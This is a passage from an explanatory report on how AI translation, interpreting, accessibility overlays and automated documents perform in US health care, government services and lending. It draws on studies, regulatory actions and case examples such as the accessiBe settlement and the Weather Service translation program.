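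Captions are easier to correct than synthetic speech. Software can show a word and replace it half a second later, when the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. With a synthetic voice, the correction would have to be spoken aloud, and the patient would have to work out which part of the earlier sentence it replaced.

Delay also affects how people talk. MITRE's group noted that speakers take turns according to cultural habits about how long to pause, and that a delayed caption can disrupt the conversation or arrive too late to be useful. Delay can cause similar problems in a clinic, where a patient who hears nothing for three seconds may repeat herself and give the software two overlapping answers.

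Automated interpreting is less reliable when several people are speaking. A child's appointment may involve the mother, the grandmother, a nurse and the child, some of them speaking at once. An interpreter in the room can see who is talking and say "the grandmother is asking". If the software reads everyone's words in one voice, the doctor may record the grandmother's guess as the mother's account. Noise and accents cause the same problems as on the telephone, and probably more in languages with few recordings to train the software on. A Somali speaker from one region may get much better service than a speaker from another.

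The scale of the problem depends on how accurate the speech recognition is. A twenty-minute visit could easily contain 2,000 spoken words. At the 95% accuracy that captioning companies reported, 100 of them would be wrong before translation began. The best current systems should do better on clear speech, but a buyer needs to know how accurate a system is with its own patients in its own rooms.

The largest difference between an AI interpreter and a professional may be that the professional stops the conversation when there is a problem. If she isn't sure whether the doctor said fifteen or fifty, she asks. She may also tell the doctor that a term has no equivalent in the patient's language, or that the patient's answer doesn't fit the question. Developers could build an AI interpreter that interrupts whenever its interpretation is uncertain, and it would be considerably safer than one that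 always produced an answer. But the system would have to detect that uncertainty, and every interruption makes the visit longer and the product seem less fluent in a sales demonstration.

Human interpreters also make mistakes, and any fair comparison with AI has to count them. For *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012), Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Among professional interpreters, 12% of errors could have affected the child's care, compared with 2% among interpreters with at least 100 hours of training. Quality therefore depends heavily on which interpreters a hospital pays for, and an AI tool that does worse than a well-trained interpreter might still match a poorly trained one.

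For a useful comparison, researchers would record real visits, have bilingual graders look for harmful errors in each language, and count how many the doctor and patient noticed and corrected. This count matters because a mother told to put the medicine in her child's ear instead of his mouth will probably ask about it, while one told to give it three times a day instead of two will probably accept the instruction.

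The Section 1557 rules set qualifications for interpreters, so a hospital that relies on AI alone for a consultation takes a legal risk. It could reduce that risk by giving the patient and the clinician a button that brings in a human interpreter, much as TDI proposed for captions.

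## What has happened in government translation?

The Section 1557 rule requires a qualified person to review machine translations of critical text, but only in health care. County governments, food-assistance offices and weather forecasters generally have more freedom to publish machine translations without review. Since 2025, federal policy has also encouraged agencies to use AI translation to save money.

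### The change in federal policy

On March 1, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order making English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order President Clinton signed in 2000, which required every federal agency to plan how people with limited English proficiency could use its services. As the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights explains, the new order does not require agencies to stop translating anything but leaves that decision to the head of each agency.

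The Attorney General's memorandum of July 2025 encouraged English-only services, announced a coordinated effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", and recommended AI for "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers". It called for "responsible" use, but according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, it gave agencies little detail on how to manage the risks. By then the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, had reportedly cancelled at least ten contracts for language services.

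*Introduction to translation technology*, a guide on a website run by the General Services Administration, tells agencies that "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." The guide cites Clinton's order as current policy, so it predates the change, and its remarks about what software can do are badly out of date. But it is still right that machine translation is cheap only until an agency pays someone to correct it.

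The memorandum and the guide both favour using the technology, but they disagree about human involvement, which accounts for most of the remaining cost. According to vendors' figures that Haynes collected, AI-assisted work still costs 30% to 50% as much as human translation. An agency that follows the memorandum and ignores the guide can save nearly all of that remaining cost too.

Michael Boyce, who leads work on generative AI at the civic technology group U.S. Digital Response, told Nextgov that agencies shouldn't switch on an AI tool and assume it works. He added that refusing to use one also creates risks. For example, someone who can't read English may be unable to use a benefits form that hasn't been translated.

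### What public websites offer

The Commission's report of May 2026, which members from both parties approved unanimously, gives the broadest picture of what people with LEP find online. Its researchers grouped 3,128 counties by the share of residents with LEP, the recent change in the foreign-born population and how urban they were, then drew 80 at random. They examined the homepages of those counties and of 153 hospitals in or near them, as well as the 31 relevant states' websites for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food.

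The researchers loaded each site with and without a pop-up blocker, which showed whether the site had a built-in translation or only a button that sent the page to a service such as Google Translate.

| Translation on the website | State SNAP sites | County sites | Hospital sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 52.5% | 81.7% |
| Machine-translation button only | 19.4% | 43.8% | 7.2% |
| Built-in translation only | 12.9% | 0% | 3.3% |
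| Both | 54.8% | 3.8% | 7.8% |

Of the 38 counties that offered any translation, 35 relied entirely on the button. Reliance on machine translation is probably higher than the table shows, because the researchers did not check whether people or software had produced the built-in translations. They also did not test any of the translations for accuracy. Only three of the 31 SNAP sites and six of the 80 county sites carried a warning that a translation might be inaccurate.

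The SNAP sites look good mainly because they offer Spanish. On 45% of them, Spanish was the only built-in language, so speakers of other languages had to rely on the translation button, if they could find it. On Georgia's site, a visitor has to click "¿Habla Español?" to open Google Translate and its long list of other languages, which a Vietnamese speaker has no obvious reason to do.

The study doesn't show whether the buttons are replacing human translation, because it recorded each site only once. In rural counties, 83% of the sites had no translation, so a button there would usually add translation rather than replace it. The counties also seem to respond to need. About 32% of those with a high share of LEP residents offered no translation, compared with 90% of those with a low share.

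Hospitals translated their websites least, yet 65% of them posted a notice or other language resource in more than ten languages. The Commission thinks this is probably because the rules under Section 1557 require such notices. Some of the notices are hard to find. At Barnesville Hospital in Ohio, a patient had to click through several pages in English to reach a document offering help in 16 other languages. Hospitals posted notices that an inspector could check for, but a patient who reads no English might never have seen them.

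### What happens at the counter

Websites are only part of the service, so the Commission also wrote to 121 community organisations that work with people with LEP. Only 20 replied, and the Commission suspects that fear or distrust after the March order stopped some others from replying. The replies can't represent the whole country, but they describe problems that a count of website buttons would miss.

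All 20 thought Spanish speakers had the best access. One organisation in the Midwest reported that staff sometimes use a phone translation app instead of calling a qualified interpreter, often because they don't know what the rules require. Others welcomed the translation tablets that hospitals give patients. Several pointed out that older clients struggle with anything online, even when the translation is good.

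Even an accurate translation tool fails if staff choose the wrong language. Schools and county offices booked Farsi interpreters for Afghans who speak Dari. Staff assumed that speakers of Mam, a Mayan language, could manage in Spanish because they came from Guatemala or Mexico. Wolof speakers rarely read or write Wolof, so a written translation would help few of them.

Chi-Ser Tran, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told the Commission that staff turn to free apps even when their office pays for telephone interpreters. To reach an interpreter they have to dial a number, enter an authorisation code and wait, whereas Google Translate is already on the phone. Staff adopt the app to save their own time, without any decision by management. This use would not appear in the tender documents or test reports that might expose a bad purchase, so an agency could approve a secure, well-tested system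 and not know what its clerks actually use.

Baltimore's immigrant affairs office told the Commission that AI had made translation faster and cheaper across many languages, but that the quality was "difficult to verify".

### Weather warnings

National Weather Service forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, have worked in both English and Spanish since the 1960s. From 2014, teams of forecasters volunteered to translate for other offices on top of their regular duties. In 2021 the service began testing AI translation, first with a Google product and then with LILT, a translation company.

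*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Weather Service and LILT staff, describes how the system learned. The team started with hurricane bulletins that San Juan had translated between 2017 and 2020. During a nine-month trial, the model drafted each new bulletin and a bilingual forecaster corrected it. After every correction, the model revised the rest of the sentence. A second person then approved the text, and the system stored each approved sentence and reused the Spanish when the same English sentence came up again.

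Translating a public hurricane advisory took 45 minutes to an hour before the trial, 10 to 15 minutes in 2022, and 5 to 7 minutes in 2023. Over the same period, the model's score rose from an estimated 65% to 99% on LILT's own measure, which tracks how closely the model's words match the version the forecasters approved. A high score is encouraging because it means forecasters had little to change, but the measure, like the word error rate for captions, gives every word equal weight. The reuse of approved sentences also makes hurricane bulletins unusually easy to translate.

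The work also exposed faults in the human translations. LILT's linguists reviewed about 44,000 sentences from San Juan and removed more than 9,000 inconsistencies, many caused by small human errors or changes in the forecasters' preferences. San Juan had also been using *tronada* for "thunderstorm", a word that Cubans and Mexicans on the staff did not recognise. The national model uses *tormenta eléctrica*.

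In the trial, forecasters had an hour to correct a translation before the system sent it out. That delay is tolerable for a hurricane that is days away, but it would make a tornado warning useless. On the current website, the models translate automatically in near real time, which MeriTalk puts at about a minute. People now do most of their work in advance, by training the models and approving their vocabulary.

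The National Weather Service also checks translations afterwards. According to Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a second AI turns every translation back into English and software looks for differences in meaning. Staff can see from the results which products and languages need more training. Visitors can also give a translation a thumbs up or down. Back-translation can hide errors, though, and readers who know no English can't judge accuracy. These checks matter more as the service expands, because the system can handle languages in which the agency has no expertise, which the National Weather Service's *Experimental NWS Translation Website* (2025) lists as one of its advantages.

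The Weather Service's AI translation still has limited coverage. *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. They offered Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The Weather Service doesn't use the AI for the emergency alerts it sends directly to mobile phones. It instead uses templates to send them in Spanish, partly because phone networks can't display some characters. From 2028, wireless carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages.

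The project's main weakness so far has been funding. Its contract with LILT expired in March 2025, and in April the agency announced that automated translations would stop until further notice. Eos (2025), a science news magazine, reported that the agency expected to restore them by April 28. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that under the new contract, the annual amount fell from about $1 million to $600,000, the agency could not start on new languages before April 2026, and it had limited ability to improve the existing models. The agency did not request money for the project in 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on the official-English order.

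That is an odd result for a policy that promotes AI translation to save money. The reduced contract costs about two cents a year for each of the 26 million people who GAO says have limited English. Officials at two regional offices told GAO that only AI could translate their products in real time, according to Smart Cities Dive, so without it the products would probably appear only in English. GAO also found that the agency had set no measurable goals for the project, and recommended that it write a plan with goals, deadlines and a budget.

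### Minnesota's six linguists

In 2022, Minnesota's legislature created a central translation office with six linguists to serve 25 state agencies. OpenAI's *Six linguists, twenty-five agencies, one translation engine* (2026) describes how they work. An agency submits a document, ChatGPT drafts the translation, and a linguist corrects every draft before it goes back to the agency. The office feeds the corrections into the system every week.

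Adam Taha, the office's director, estimates that this saves the state $120,000 to $140,000 a month that it would otherwise pay to outside translators. The office handles 400 to 600 requests a month, mainly in Spanish, Hmong and Somali.

The six linguists probably have time to make real corrections, though the load is heavy. If outside translation would have cost 20 cents a word, the savings correspond to 600,000 to 700,000 words a month, or roughly 5,000 words per linguist per working day. That is about the length of 20 Seattle discharge sheets, with a little over 20 minutes to check each. The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not explain how Taha calculated the savings.

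The quality figures are harder to interpret. Before the office opened, native speakers rated ChatGPT's Spanish translations above human ones without knowing which were which. OpenAI does not say how many raters or documents were involved, and it mentions no such test for Somali or Hmong. It reports that "baseline accuracy" in Somali rose from about 90% to 94–95% as the corrections accumulated, but does not define accuracy. Even if it means that 95% of sentences are correct, many letters would still contain a faulty sentence before review, so the linguists are still needed.

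OpenAI sells the product, so it has an incentive to publish a flattering account. The same caution applies to San José, where, according to a vendor, the cost of translating public meetings fell from $400,000 to $82,000 with AI. The savings don't show whether residents could follow the meetings.

### A vaccine page and an asylum claim

In January 2021, a Virginia Department of Health page said in English that the COVID-19 vaccine was not required. The Spanish version, produced with Google Translate, read "la vacuna no es necesaria", which many readers would take to mean that nobody needed the vaccine. The department's other main sources of translation were three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services, according to MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap*.

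The department stood by the wording. According to WAVY, a Virginia television station, its spokeswoman said that many Spanish speakers would read it as intended. She had a point, because *necesaria* can mean "compulsory", but *obligatoria* would have removed the doubt, and a Spanish-speaking reviewer could have made the change in seconds. The software produced an ambiguous word without taking the page's purpose into account. A better score on a general accuracy test would not have been much protection against this, since machine translation already does best in Spanish.

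Nobody measured whether the sentence discouraged anyone from getting the vaccine. The publicity does not seem to have changed the department's habits. A month later, a journalist found that the Spanish version of its new vaccine registration site was also produced with Google Translate (Graham, *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*).

In immigration courts, the applicant has to supply English translations, so the cost and the risk fall on the person with the least money. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan whose asylum claim a US court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement referred to other people. A translator who later reviewed the papers found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". The judge had no way of knowing that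 software had caused the discrepancy.

### What separates the better deployments

Minnesota and Virginia both used general-purpose software. The most important difference was that Minnesota had someone who could read the translation, had time to correct it and was responsible for it before the public saw it. Virginia apparently had nobody in that position. The Weather Service gave up that check for speed, but only after spending years on a narrow kind of text where the same sentences recur. A county that puts a translation button on its homepage has neither safeguard, and the button has to translate everything from tax deadlines to evacuation routes.

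The two states also saved money in different ways. Minnesota paid outside vendors less while employing its own linguists, whereas Virginia saved by not having any. This fits the idea that cheap tools do most harm where an institution also cuts the people who could judge them, though a handful of cases can't establish it. The cases are also a skewed sample, because vendors and agencies publicise their successes, journalists and lawyers find the failures, and neither group pays attention to ordinary county websites.

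Published error rates would settle much of this, but they are rare. For the Weather Service, the available figure is LILT's measure of agreement with the agency's forecasters. For Minnesota, it is a percentage that the state's supplier gives in an article without defining it. Neither figure is a count of harmful errors like the one in the Seattle study.

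## Do automated tools make websites and documents accessible?

A county can add an accessibility overlay to its homepage by pasting in a line of code, as it would add a translation button. The overlay is a script that tries to repair accessibility faults as the page loads. Prices usually start at about $50 a month, according to *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, Kubesch's talk on her master's research. Whether the repairs help depends on how blind people's software reads a page.

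### How a screen reader reads a page

A screen reader turns a web page into speech or braille. It works from the page's code and uses little of its visual appearance. The browser uses the code to build an "accessibility tree", which gives each element a role, such as button or heading, and a name. If a programmer codes the checkout button as a button, the user hears "Checkout, button". But if it is only a coloured box that responds to mouse clicks, the user may never learn that it does anything.

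Blind users often skim a page by jumping from heading to heading, so one whose headings aren't marked in the code is slow to use. Screen readers follow the order of the code, which may differ from the order on the screen. For images, they read out alternative text (alt text), a short description stored in the code.

Programmers can also add labels called ARIA attributes, which change what the screen reader announces without changing how the page looks. One of them hides an element from screen readers, which is useful for decoration, but hiding a checkout button this way would make the shop unusable for people who rely on screen readers. HTTP Archive (2025), which surveys the code of millions of websites, found that about two-thirds of sites use this attribute to hide something.

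Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, describes two kinds of overlay. One is a toolbar that lets visitors change settings such as text size and contrast. The other runs in the background, looking for missing alt text, unlabelled buttons and similar faults, and adds what is missing. Some products do both. An overlay does not change the site's own code, so it must repeat the repairs on every visit.

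### What software can check

A conventional checker can measure contrast exactly, but it will accept the word "Figure" as alt text for a graph. It also can't check whether a reading order makes sense or whether an error message would help anyone fix the error.

*Flow-A11y* (2026) cites estimates that conventional checkers reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures. *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation* (Kumar, Padath and Wang, 2025) cites a lower range of 25% to 30%. These figures depend on the sample and on how failures are counted, since a label missing from a thousand pages could count as one failure or a thousand. On any of these estimates, a site that passes an automatic check may still have many faults.

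Faults that appear only when someone uses the page are especially easy for automated checkers to miss. The official test cases from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes WCAG, include few examples of them, so *InterA11y* (2026) added 58 rules of its own to test checkers on ten WCAG requirements.

Large language models can judge some things that older checkers can't. Van de Hoef and colleagues' *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* describes a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, with tailored prompts, found 88% of the faults that researchers had planted, while Google's Lighthouse, a widely used conventional checker, found 24%. In another study, a language model also reported faults that did not exist. Newer models should do better, but finding a fault is easier than repairing it on a live page without breaking something else.

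### What blind and low-vision users found

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2024). Twenty of the 47 had abandoned websites or visited them less because of overlays. Among the 34 who rated how well overlays worked, 16 chose "not at all effective", 8 "not very effective", 7 "somewhat effective" and 3 "very effective".

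The most common complaints were a wrong reading order (64%) and missing or wrong labels on form fields (62%). Many sites have these faults without an overlay, so the overlay may have failed to fix them rather than caused them. But 51% reported that the overlay's built-in screen reader clashed with their own, a problem only an overlay could cause. Two voices spoke at once, or the overlay took over their keyboard shortcuts. Some users had this problem on sites they had to use, such as those of utility companies.

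The researchers recruited survey respondents through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, which had barred the overlay company accessiBe from its convention in 2021. The respondents may therefore have been more hostile to overlays than most blind people. Some found overlays useful for adjusting text size or contrast, according to CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers.

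Kubesch copied a music festival's website and tested the copy with and without overlays, to separate the overlays' effects from the site's existing faults. The copy failed 26 WCAG requirements. The automatic repairs fixed two, but one overlay broke two others, which left the total at 26. Kubesch did not switch on the toolbar features, so the test did not measure how much they would have helped.

Some of the repairs were wrong. One overlay turned a bold sentence in the middle of a paragraph, download links and the text of the cookie banner into headings. It described a drawing of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face" and a photograph of musicians as "A group of people in a room", leaving out their instruments. An ordinary checker would pass both images because each has alt text.

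Kubesch then watched 21 people with permanent visual impairments use websites with overlays. More than a third never noticed an overlay. They rated the sites easiest to use, and ratings fell as people interacted more with the overlays. But people who were already struggling may have been more likely to open an overlay's toolbar, so this doesn't prove that the overlays made the sites harder to use.

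Even so, six participants wanted to use an overlay alongside their own devices and settings, and one wanted to use only an overlay. Eleven wanted to keep using only their own devices and settings. One overlay had put a dark background behind text that some participants could not otherwise read. Kubesch attributes much of the enthusiasm to the volunteers' goodwill towards new tools and their wish for any kind of access on a web that is mostly inaccessible.

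Newer AI tools still leave serious accessibility faults. *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2025) tested three overlays on two websites with planted faults. Automatic checkers reported an improvement, but the researchers still found major faults when they tested the sites with a keyboard and a screen reader. A fuller study, *Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026), found that the overlays could fix some missing alt text and form labels. Many severe errors remained, even on pages that the overlays reported as "100% compliant".

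### The accessiBe case

The owner of a small online shop usually can't use a screen reader and sees only the overlay's icon and compliance report, so they have to rely largely on the vendor's claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, objected to the claims of one vendor, accessiBe.

AccessiBe claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In a complaint announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that the plug-in had not made all its users' sites compliant and that the claims were "false, misleading, or unsubstantiated". It also alleged that accessiBe had made articles and reviews look like independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers.

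AccessiBe agreed to settle, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in April 2025. The company had to pay $1 million. The order forbids it to claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence for this. AccessiBe also may not present paid reviews as independent or misrepresent other important facts about its products.

The order still lets accessiBe sell the plug-in and does not fix the websites that use it. Roselli, in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, cites reports that the company's revenue was $51.3 million in 2024, so the $1 million payment was only about one week's sales. Roselli, a long-standing critic of overlays, expected the ruling to be more useful to staff trying to talk their managers out of buying one.

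Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who represents blind people, had urged the FTC to approve the order. In her comment, published in LFLegal's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025), she argued that false promises had kept businesses from repairing their sites properly, and that some that bought the product to avoid a lawsuit were sued anyway. According to LFLegal (2025), the flower delivery company BloomsyBox bought a rival overlay from UserWay, was sued by a blind customer who couldn't use its site, and then sued UserWay for misrepresenting what the overlay could do.

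### Do overlays attract lawsuits?

Critics of overlays often say that about a fifth, or about a quarter, of American web accessibility lawsuits are against sites that already have one. Both figures come from counts by UsableNet, which sells competing accessibility services. The first is from its *2023 Year End Report* and the second from its *2024 Year End Report*. The monthly figures in its *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* add up to a slightly higher share.

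| Year | Lawsuits counted | Against sites with overlays or widgets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,605 | 933 | 20% |
| 2024 | More than 4,000 | 1,023 (December partly predicted) | About 25% |
| 2025 | 5,114 | 1,416 | 28% |

Other counts differ. ObservePoint gives 22.6% for the first half of 2025. The *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* gives 37% for the whole year, but it includes only 1,432 lawsuits.

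These figures don't show whether an overlay makes a lawsuit more or less likely, because that depends on what share of the businesses at risk of being sued have one. Suppose 28% of lawsuits are against sites with overlays. If 10% of the businesses at risk have overlays, those businesses are sued at 3.5 times the rate of the others. If 40% have them, they are sued about 40% less often, and the overlays might be protecting them.

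HTTP Archive found overlays on about 2% of desktop sites, but on only 0.2% of the 1,000 most visited. Taken at face value, the 2% figure would mean that sites with overlays are sued about 19 times as often as others, but it covers websites of every kind, most of which no American plaintiff would sue. In 2025, 70% of the lawsuits were against online shops, and small shops worried about being sued are probably the most likely to buy an overlay.

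Some companies may have bought an overlay in response to an earlier lawsuit. UsableNet (2023) records whether a widget was on the site on the day of the lawsuit, and 45% of federal lawsuits in 2025 were against companies that had been sued before. Lawyers may also look for overlays as a sign of an inaccessible site, as some of the blind users interviewed by Makati and colleagues did.

The more than 1,400 lawsuits in one year do show that an overlay doesn't make a site immune from being sued, and that any vendor promising immunity is wrong. But sites without overlays are also at risk. *Retail websites worst for accessibility, report finds* (Williams, 2026) reports that 95.9% of the million homepages tested by the non-profit WebAIM had detectable WCAG failures, and that shopping sites had 27% more errors than average.

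Some vendors now largely agree with their critics. AudioEye, which HTTP Archive lists among the main overlay providers, warns that toolbars and widgets "do not hold up in court" and puts their share of 2025 lawsuits at 38%. Level Access, which owns UserWay, advises businesses to build accessibility into how they design, code and publish. Both companies sell broader services, so this advice also suits their business. But it is consistent with Hartman and Gorichanaz's results, which suggest that automatic repair can fix some simple faults if people find and fix the rest.

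### The government deadline that moved

The Justice Department's April 2024 rule requires state and local governments' websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 level AA. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until April 24, 2026 to comply. Smaller ones, and special districts such as water authorities, had until April 26, 2027.

Four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice (2026) postponed it to April 26, 2027, and the second to April 26, 2028. It said it had "overestimated the capabilities (whether staffing or technology)" of the governments concerned. In 2024 it had justified the original dates partly by noting that more technology was available than in 2010, when it first consulted on a rule. It now says that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so governments need staff to do more of the work, and many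 don't have them.

A member of Congress warned the department that AI could not reliably repair science and mathematics material without human oversight, and that rushing could introduce errors. An association of schools feared that the deadline would push districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking", a form of symbolic compliance that overlays make easy. The department also noted that governments had been using generative AI to produce large amounts of new content that may itself be inaccessible.

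Disability and accessibility organisations opposed any delay. They argued that the rule followed 14 years of consultation and was already a compromise between disabled people's needs and governments' resources. In their experience, even complex teaching software can be accessible if its makers plan for it from the start. They said a delay would penalise the universities that had done the work and shut disabled students out of courses for longer. They pointed out that the law already excuses a government from any step that would impose an undue burden.

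The department replied that assessing and documenting that defence, and perhaps arguing it in court, would take time a government could spend on repairs. It accepted that some people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them, but expected the extra year to produce better compliance eventually. That is possible, but the new rule changes only the dates and sets no interim targets. The department also says it may propose changes to the rule's substance, which gives a hesitant government a reason to wait.

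The department estimates that the delay will save $2.8 billion over ten years in today's money. About $1.0 billion of this comes from paying the start-up costs a year later, and the remaining $1.7 billion from counting one less year of upkeep in the ten-year calculation. The department could not quantify what disabled people lose by waiting, so the estimate can't show whether the delay is worth it.

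Governments can still be sued during the delay. The department says the delay does not suspend their existing ADA duties, and so does Palamountain (2026), a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses in accessibility cases.

### Can AI repair documents?

PDFs are a large part of the work. The format was designed to make a page look the same everywhere, so a PDF may record where every character goes without recording which line is a heading or which numbers belong to the same table row. An accessible PDF needs hidden tags that supply this structure. Equations are harder, because a small raised 2 has to be identified as an exponent, or a screen reader may read "x squared" as "x two".

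Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than 3.2% of scholarly PDFs published between 2014 and 2023 met the main accessibility criteria tested, and about three-quarters met none. They tested whether language models could judge a PDF's accessibility. They edited 35 papers to create examples of good and bad practice, and had experts confirm the correct answers. The best of five models, GPT-4-Turbo, was right 85% of the time.

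The models did worst, particularly with alt text, when the right answer was that an element was absent or that there was too little information to judge. A tool with this weakness may approve a document that it should refer to a person. Kumar and colleagues recommend using conventional checkers for technical faults, language models for questions of meaning, and people for the remaining cases.

Converting a whole document is harder than judging one. *Use of LLMs in preparing accessible scientific papers* (2025) tested whether language models could convert existing papers into accessible versions without worked examples. They could, but "the reliability is not too good". This supports the warning about science material, though both studies used models now well out of date. A university could test current models on its own documents. It could also test its accessibility checker with the method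 from *PDFa11yMut* (2026), which adds structural faults to PDFs that had passed automatic validation and measures how many the validators detect.

It is often better to publish a web page than a PDF. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) describes university courses that rewrote PDFs as web pages because staff were updating material faster than anyone could review and repair it. When someone edits the original of a software-generated PDF, the whole document has to be tagged again, while a web page keeps its structure. Web pages can also store equations in a form that screen reader users can move through piece by piece. Anyone who wants a PDF can still print one from the page.

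### Can AI describe images?

AI has done better at describing images when a person works with it. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), university disability staff wrote alt text for figures from human–computer interaction papers, with and without generative AI. Experts in that field rated the AI-assisted descriptions higher on every measure of quality. The descriptions staff wrote without AI tended to lack detail, especially about how the parts of a figure related to each other.

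AI can help disability staff describe figures from subjects they may never have studied. But one expert complained that an AI-assisted description "parrots the image contents" without any logical reasoning. A blind student reading about a graph needs to know what it shows about the paper's argument, and a list of its colours and axes may not explain that. The researchers expected staff to correct the AI's errors and trim its wordiness, but staff did not always do so.

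## What happens when AI writes required notices, plans and case reviews?

The disability staff who left an AI's image descriptions uncorrected could have compared them with the figure, but someone who receives a loan refusal, a child's education plan or a decision on an insurance claim usually sees only the finished document. The law requires these documents so that somebody will think about the individual case, and software can now write a convincing one when nobody has.

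### Do required disclosures help?

Laws often require firms to give people information and let them decide for themselves. This is called mandated disclosure, and examples include loan terms, privacy policies and consent forms for surgery. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that it usually fails even when everyone obeys the law, and they trace the failure to legislators, firms and readers.

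Legislators like disclosure because it responds to a scandal without spending public money or banning anything, so they keep requiring more of it. Firms gain little by making the information easy to use, and their lawyers have good reason to make it long. Dozens of other documents usually compete for the reader's attention, and few people notice a disclosure, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One harm is that legislators may feel they have dealt with a problem once they have required a form. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

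Critics accept many of the examples but not the conclusion. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the two professors overreach by ignoring the many cases in which disclosure seems to work. For instance, Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose afterwards. They also found that food poisoning fell, but later researchers disputed this. A diner can use a letter grade in a second, and a restaurant may clean its kitchen to avoid a bad grade even if most diners never look. Bubb takes a milder position in the subtitle of another reply, *TMI?*, writing that the best design for disclosure "Remains TBD".

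AI makes disclosures cheaper to write without giving anyone more time to read them, so it could easily make the overload worse. AI can also help readers, who can now ask a chatbot what a forty-page contract would cost them. But a chatbot can only work from what is in the document, so if a bank's letter gives the wrong reason for refusing a loan, even a clear summary will repeat it.

### How does a lender find its reasons?

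Much of the criticism of disclosure does not apply to refusal notices, which are short, concern one person and arrive when that person has a reason to read them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, says the notices serve two purposes. They discourage lenders from discriminating and help expose those that do, and they show applicants what to improve or which mistake to correct. Both purposes depend on the lender giving its real reasons.

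With a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor and the lender refuses anyone below a passing score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender can identify the reasons for a refusal by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented case.

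| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 70 | 25 | 40 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 35 | 40 | 10 | 15 |

The main reason is a short credit history by one method and high card balances by the other. A notice listing both would serve the applicant reasonably well. If the notice listed only the main reason, she would either pay down her cards or wait for her history to lengthen, depending on which method the lender had chosen.

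Machine-learning models are harder to explain because their factors interact. Suppose a short history alone lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and high balances alone lower it by 20, but together they lower it by 70. A common way to divide the 70 points is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It averages what a factor adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

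Share of history = ½ × [10 + (70 − 20)] = 30

Share of balances = ½ × [20 + (70 − 10)] = 40

With more factors, the calculation averages over every possible order. Twenty factors have more than two billion billion possible orders, so software usually takes shortcuts.

The shares add up to 70, but they don't show what the applicant should do to get the loan. If she missed the passing score by 55 points, paying down her cards would be enough on its own, because it would recover 60. A longer credit history alone would recover only 50, which is not enough, even though her short history is also a true reason for the refusal.

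### When the checklist is wrong

The lender still has to put the result into words. The cheapest way is to match each factor to the nearest item on the sample form in Regulation B, which has a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. The form dates from a time when lenders mostly considered income, debts and payment history, so the checklist has no boxes for other data a modern model may use, such as where someone shops or what she does for a living.

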